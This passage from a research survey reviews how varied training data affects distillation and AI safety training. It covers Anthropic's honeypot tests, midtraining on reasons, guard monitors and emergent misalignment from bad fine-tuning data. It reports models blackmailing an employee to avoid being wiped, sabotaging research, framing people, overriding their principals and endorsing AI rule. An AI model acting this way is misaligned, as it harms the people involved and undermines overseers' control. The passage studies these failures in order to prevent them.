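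The benefit of varied prompts may also depend on the student writing fresh answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which adding prompts made results worse when the student's initial answers stayed fixed, but better when the student kept writing new ones. Song and Zheng caution that the study relied on single runs, which used different numbers of tokens.

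### Does prompt variety prevent the failures?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the variety of prompts affects looping. Bao and colleagues varied the models but used the same prompts throughout. Fu and colleagues varied the prompts, but they measured how much the student learned, using a teacher and student that work well together. A direct test would use a pair that collapses and correct for the different stop tokens. It would then train the student once on similar prompts and once on the same number of varied prompts, and compare how often it loops.

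The indirect evidence suggests that the match between the models matters more. In *Mismatch Matters*, the student fell into loops even though it saw about 17,000 problems in a single pass. Wang and colleagues saw answers grow and shrink even in runs with one answer per prompt, their most varied setting. By contrast, the well-matched student that Fu and colleagues trained on a single problem didn't collapse, and still scored 68.4% after 1,000 updates. All of these prompts were about mathematics, though, so a wider range of subjects might have a different effect.

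The choice of prompts can still affect how varied the student's output stays. Li and colleagues fixed some failing runs by using prompts from the teacher's own post-training data. This brought the student's most probable tokens closer to the teacher's but also greatly reduced the student's entropy, so they recommend mixing in prompts from outside that data.

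## Safety training across varied settings: Anthropic's experiments on Claude

Developers can't collect safety training examples for every situation a model will meet, so good behaviour has to carry over to settings missing from the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic worked on this with its Claude models. One experiment varied the settings around users' requests while keeping the requests the same, and scores on safety tests improved slightly faster, though training on better answers brought much larger gains.

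### Tests with a harmful shortcut

The tests, which the team calls honeypots, give the model a goal and a chance to reach it by doing something unethical. In one, the model works as an email agent with the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. In the other two tests, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The people and companies are fictional. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter version of the post.

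Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, another part of training might have encouraged it, or safety training might not have covered these situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think this lack of coverage was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools, while in the honeypots the model acts on its own by calling tools.

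Further reinforcement learning on safety data made misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends) less common, whereas accidental rewards for misalignment would have made it more common. When Anthropic's researchers gave the AI in the research test a name other than Claude, it misbehaved much more often. Safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves more than how an AI in general should behave.

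### The same requests in different settings

The diversity experiment applied reinforcement learning to the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 after some initial fine-tuning. The ordinary safety environments (prompts paired with a way of scoring the response) covered many topics, but in most of them a user made a harmful request or tried to get around the model's safety training, with a short system prompt or none. For the varied version, the team added tool definitions and longer, more diverse system prompts without changing the user's message. The tools were never useful for the request and a human user always took part, so these environments still differed a lot from the honeypots.

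Mixing the varied environments with the ordinary ones made honeypot scores improve faster. The post's results section calls the difference small but significant, although its introduction says the new environments "substantially reduced" misalignment. The topics and user requests stayed the same, so they can't explain the gain.

The effect has several possible explanations besides variety. The team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have produced it. Some of the new system prompts also described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. This makes the request harder to judge, and the model may have learned from the difficulty instead of the variety. The honeypots contain tools and detailed system prompts, so the change also made the training format more like the test format. The team could have separated variety from resemblance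 by varying the settings just as much without including tools.

The result fits the Sokoban experiments, in which models ignored a part of the prompt that had never changed during training. If refusal training uses only plain chats, a model may link refusal to that setting.

### Better reasons in the answers

Anthropic also tried training on scenarios much like the tests. The team generated tens of thousands of new honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts only lowered its average misalignment rate on the three tests from 22% to 15%.

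The team then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the system prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The best version of this instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and oppose deception. The model declined to misbehave in both datasets, but the new answers contained more reasoning about its values.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
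|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, ordinary answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers with better reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The team repeated some of these measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the drop from 15% to 3% comes from the answers rather than the amount of data.

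In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be free to do more without human approval. This dataset matched a honeypot dataset 28 times its size. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers many more situations. Honeypot training had not improved results on that kind of assessment.

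The team's other tests suggest that the improvement came from the quality of the answers rather than from more varied data. In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Training on the advice data without this step lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 19%.

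In an earlier step, Claude rewrote the prompts to make them more realistic and to remove patterns that appeared too often, such as users introducing themselves by name. Leaving out this step raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. This comparison comes closer to testing the prompts, but they already covered many principles and types of scenario, so it shows only that this last revision added little. A better test of variety would be to train a model on advice about a single kind of dilemma, which the team didn't do.

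The advice data were chats without tool use, just like the old safety data, yet they nearly eliminated misalignment in tests that involve tools. The lack of tools therefore can't have been the only problem with the old data. What those chats taught, or failed to teach, must have mattered too.

### The method on another company's model

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the approach for Gemini 3 Flash. It trained the model on single-turn advice chats and tested it in four different settings, including long conversations with a user who has delusions and tasks that require tools. The training improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant.

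The team also found that uniform data can teach a model to overuse a behavior. To teach the model to show initiative appropriately, the team wrote examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The dataset had no examples in which asking was the wrong response. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped a lot with such problems, because it covered kinds of requests that the safety data left out.

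Some repeated patterns don't show up in safety scores. In one dataset, many answers began by directly accepting or rejecting the user's premise. Filtering out these examples reduced the share of the model's own answers that began this way from 52% to 41%, while its score on the delusion test stayed about the same. The team therefore searches the data for patterns before training. They ask a language model to list features that recur across batches, then count those features in a larger sample.

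### Teaching the reasons before the behaviour

The same fine-tuning examples may fit several reasons for the behavior they show. Midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, can teach a model the reasons through ordinary documents. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), researchers working with Anthropic demonstrated this with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B. They trained one copy on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

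Varying the fine-tuning examples is therefore not the only way to influence what a model learns from them. The team next wrote documents about why an AI should accept being replaced, and tested two larger models on a set of agentic misalignment scenarios. The table compares the full method with fine-tuning on chats that included written reasoning:

| Model | Starting misalignment rate | Chats with reasoning | Midtraining and chats |
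|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With midtraining, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar result. Total training may not have decreased, because midtraining used 41 million tokens. On Qwen3-32B, the advantage over chats with reasoning also disappeared once there were enough of these chats, and the results of both methods were close to zero.

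Li and colleagues also compared explaining the values behind a list of five rules with adding more detailed rules, using the same amount of training data for each. Both reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on similar documents. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To vary the documents, they had Claude list about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then split them into several thousand subtypes and write several documents for each. They found that documents imitating pretraining data worked best. They also believe that the variety of formats helped, but they didn't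 vary the number of formats while keeping everything else fixed. The blackmail rate also kept falling as the dataset grew to 350 million tokens, so much of the gain may come from the amount of data.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect can be fragile. Their models chose crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, a model of about 110 billion parameters trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and cost favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the correct choice was the cheapest crew, even though it broke the charter. With this change, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

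The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so the model couldn't learn from them which was right. A few examples in which the motives conflict can therefore affect the model more than a huge number of documents, and a developer may gain more by deliberately including such examples than by adding more of the usual kind.

Midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. The same model followed two such rules 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% of the time without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%.

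The two teams also got different results with reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's experiments, models that had read the constitution documents kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Anthropic's environments rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while the ship task rewarded choices that fitted both motives. The effects of midtraining may last only when later rewards encourage the same behaviour.

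### Perfect scores on a few tests

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests. A good score on these tests does not always show that good behaviour carries over to new settings, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios built to resemble them. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training data.

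Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods work as models grow. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

Later tests support the caution about other scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found newer models from several companies, including Anthropic, overriding the people they worked for in other simulated settings. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so their results are weak evidence of how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

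More varied safety data don't always help, either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which flag bad behaviour by other models. Training one guard on several additional kinds of failure reliably helped it detect scheming of a kind missing from its training data, but the added variety made no difference to detecting some other kinds of failure, or made detection worse. The baseline was several guards, each trained on one additional kind of failure, so the gain on scheming doesn't come simply from covering more kinds.

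*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay without experiments, distinguishes two ways to widen safety training. Developers can vary the context of a decision, as Anthropic did with tools and system prompts, or add new kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user copy the model outside its developer's control. The essay warns that adding new kinds of decision could backfire if it teaches a model conclusions about its goals that conflict with the rest of its training. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and reject those conclusions.

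### How few bad examples it takes

Bad behaviour can carry over to new settings too. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Some of the models endorsed extremist politics or rule by AI. The effect didn't appear when the training prompts explained that the insecure code was for teaching, so it depended on the context of the requests as well as the code.

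If varied examples help good behaviour spread, they might do the same for bad behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how many bad examples this takes. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, most of them on other subjects. About 45% of its answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 5% before fine-tuning. Training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) produced a slightly higher rate than training on the full set, while a random 1% (59) had little effect.

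The result for 59 examples may reflect too little training. The team trained for one pass in batches of 16, which gives about four updates, fewer than the ten needed for the learning rate to reach its full value. When they repeated the examples so that every model received the same number of updates, the 1% that their method rated most influential produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the 1% rated least influential produced hardly any. The method compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient that would make misaligned answers more likely, much as Prismatic Synthesis uses gradients to compare mathematics problems.

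So a few dozen well-chosen examples can be enough, and thousands more of the same kind add little. All 5,900 examples gave bad career advice, so this doesn't show that variety is irrelevant. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when a dataset mixed correct and incorrect answers, the effect also depended on the share of incorrect ones.

Models differ in how easily this happens. Every model that Paulo and colleagues tested became more misaligned after training on bad advice, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect from insecure code in only 2 of 12 open models. Bad advice may be a stronger cause than insecure code, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also found lower rates of misalignment after training on code.

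### Which settings bad behaviour reaches

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a prompt from its task by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations. The models misbehaved most on prompts with the same task, and changing the topic made less difference. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring would therefore be more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text.

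The team's attempts to repair the models suggest that good behaviour may spread more easily than misalignment. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any single combination brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it. If good behaviour spread in the same way as misalignment, safety data that cover many topics in one format would leave large gaps, as Anthropic's ordinary environments seem to have done.

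Two other studies give reason to doubt that such repairs are complete. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported that misalignment disappeared after a few good examples, but attributed most of this effect to a difference in answer length. When the researchers equalized the lengths, most of the quick recovery disappeared.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which made the questions more like the insecure code data. Similarly, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models misbehave more on prompts whose internal representations are closer to those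 of the harmful training data (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between misbehavior and distance). To know whether safety training has worked, developers therefore also need to vary the settings of their tests and include some that resemble any bad data the model has seen.
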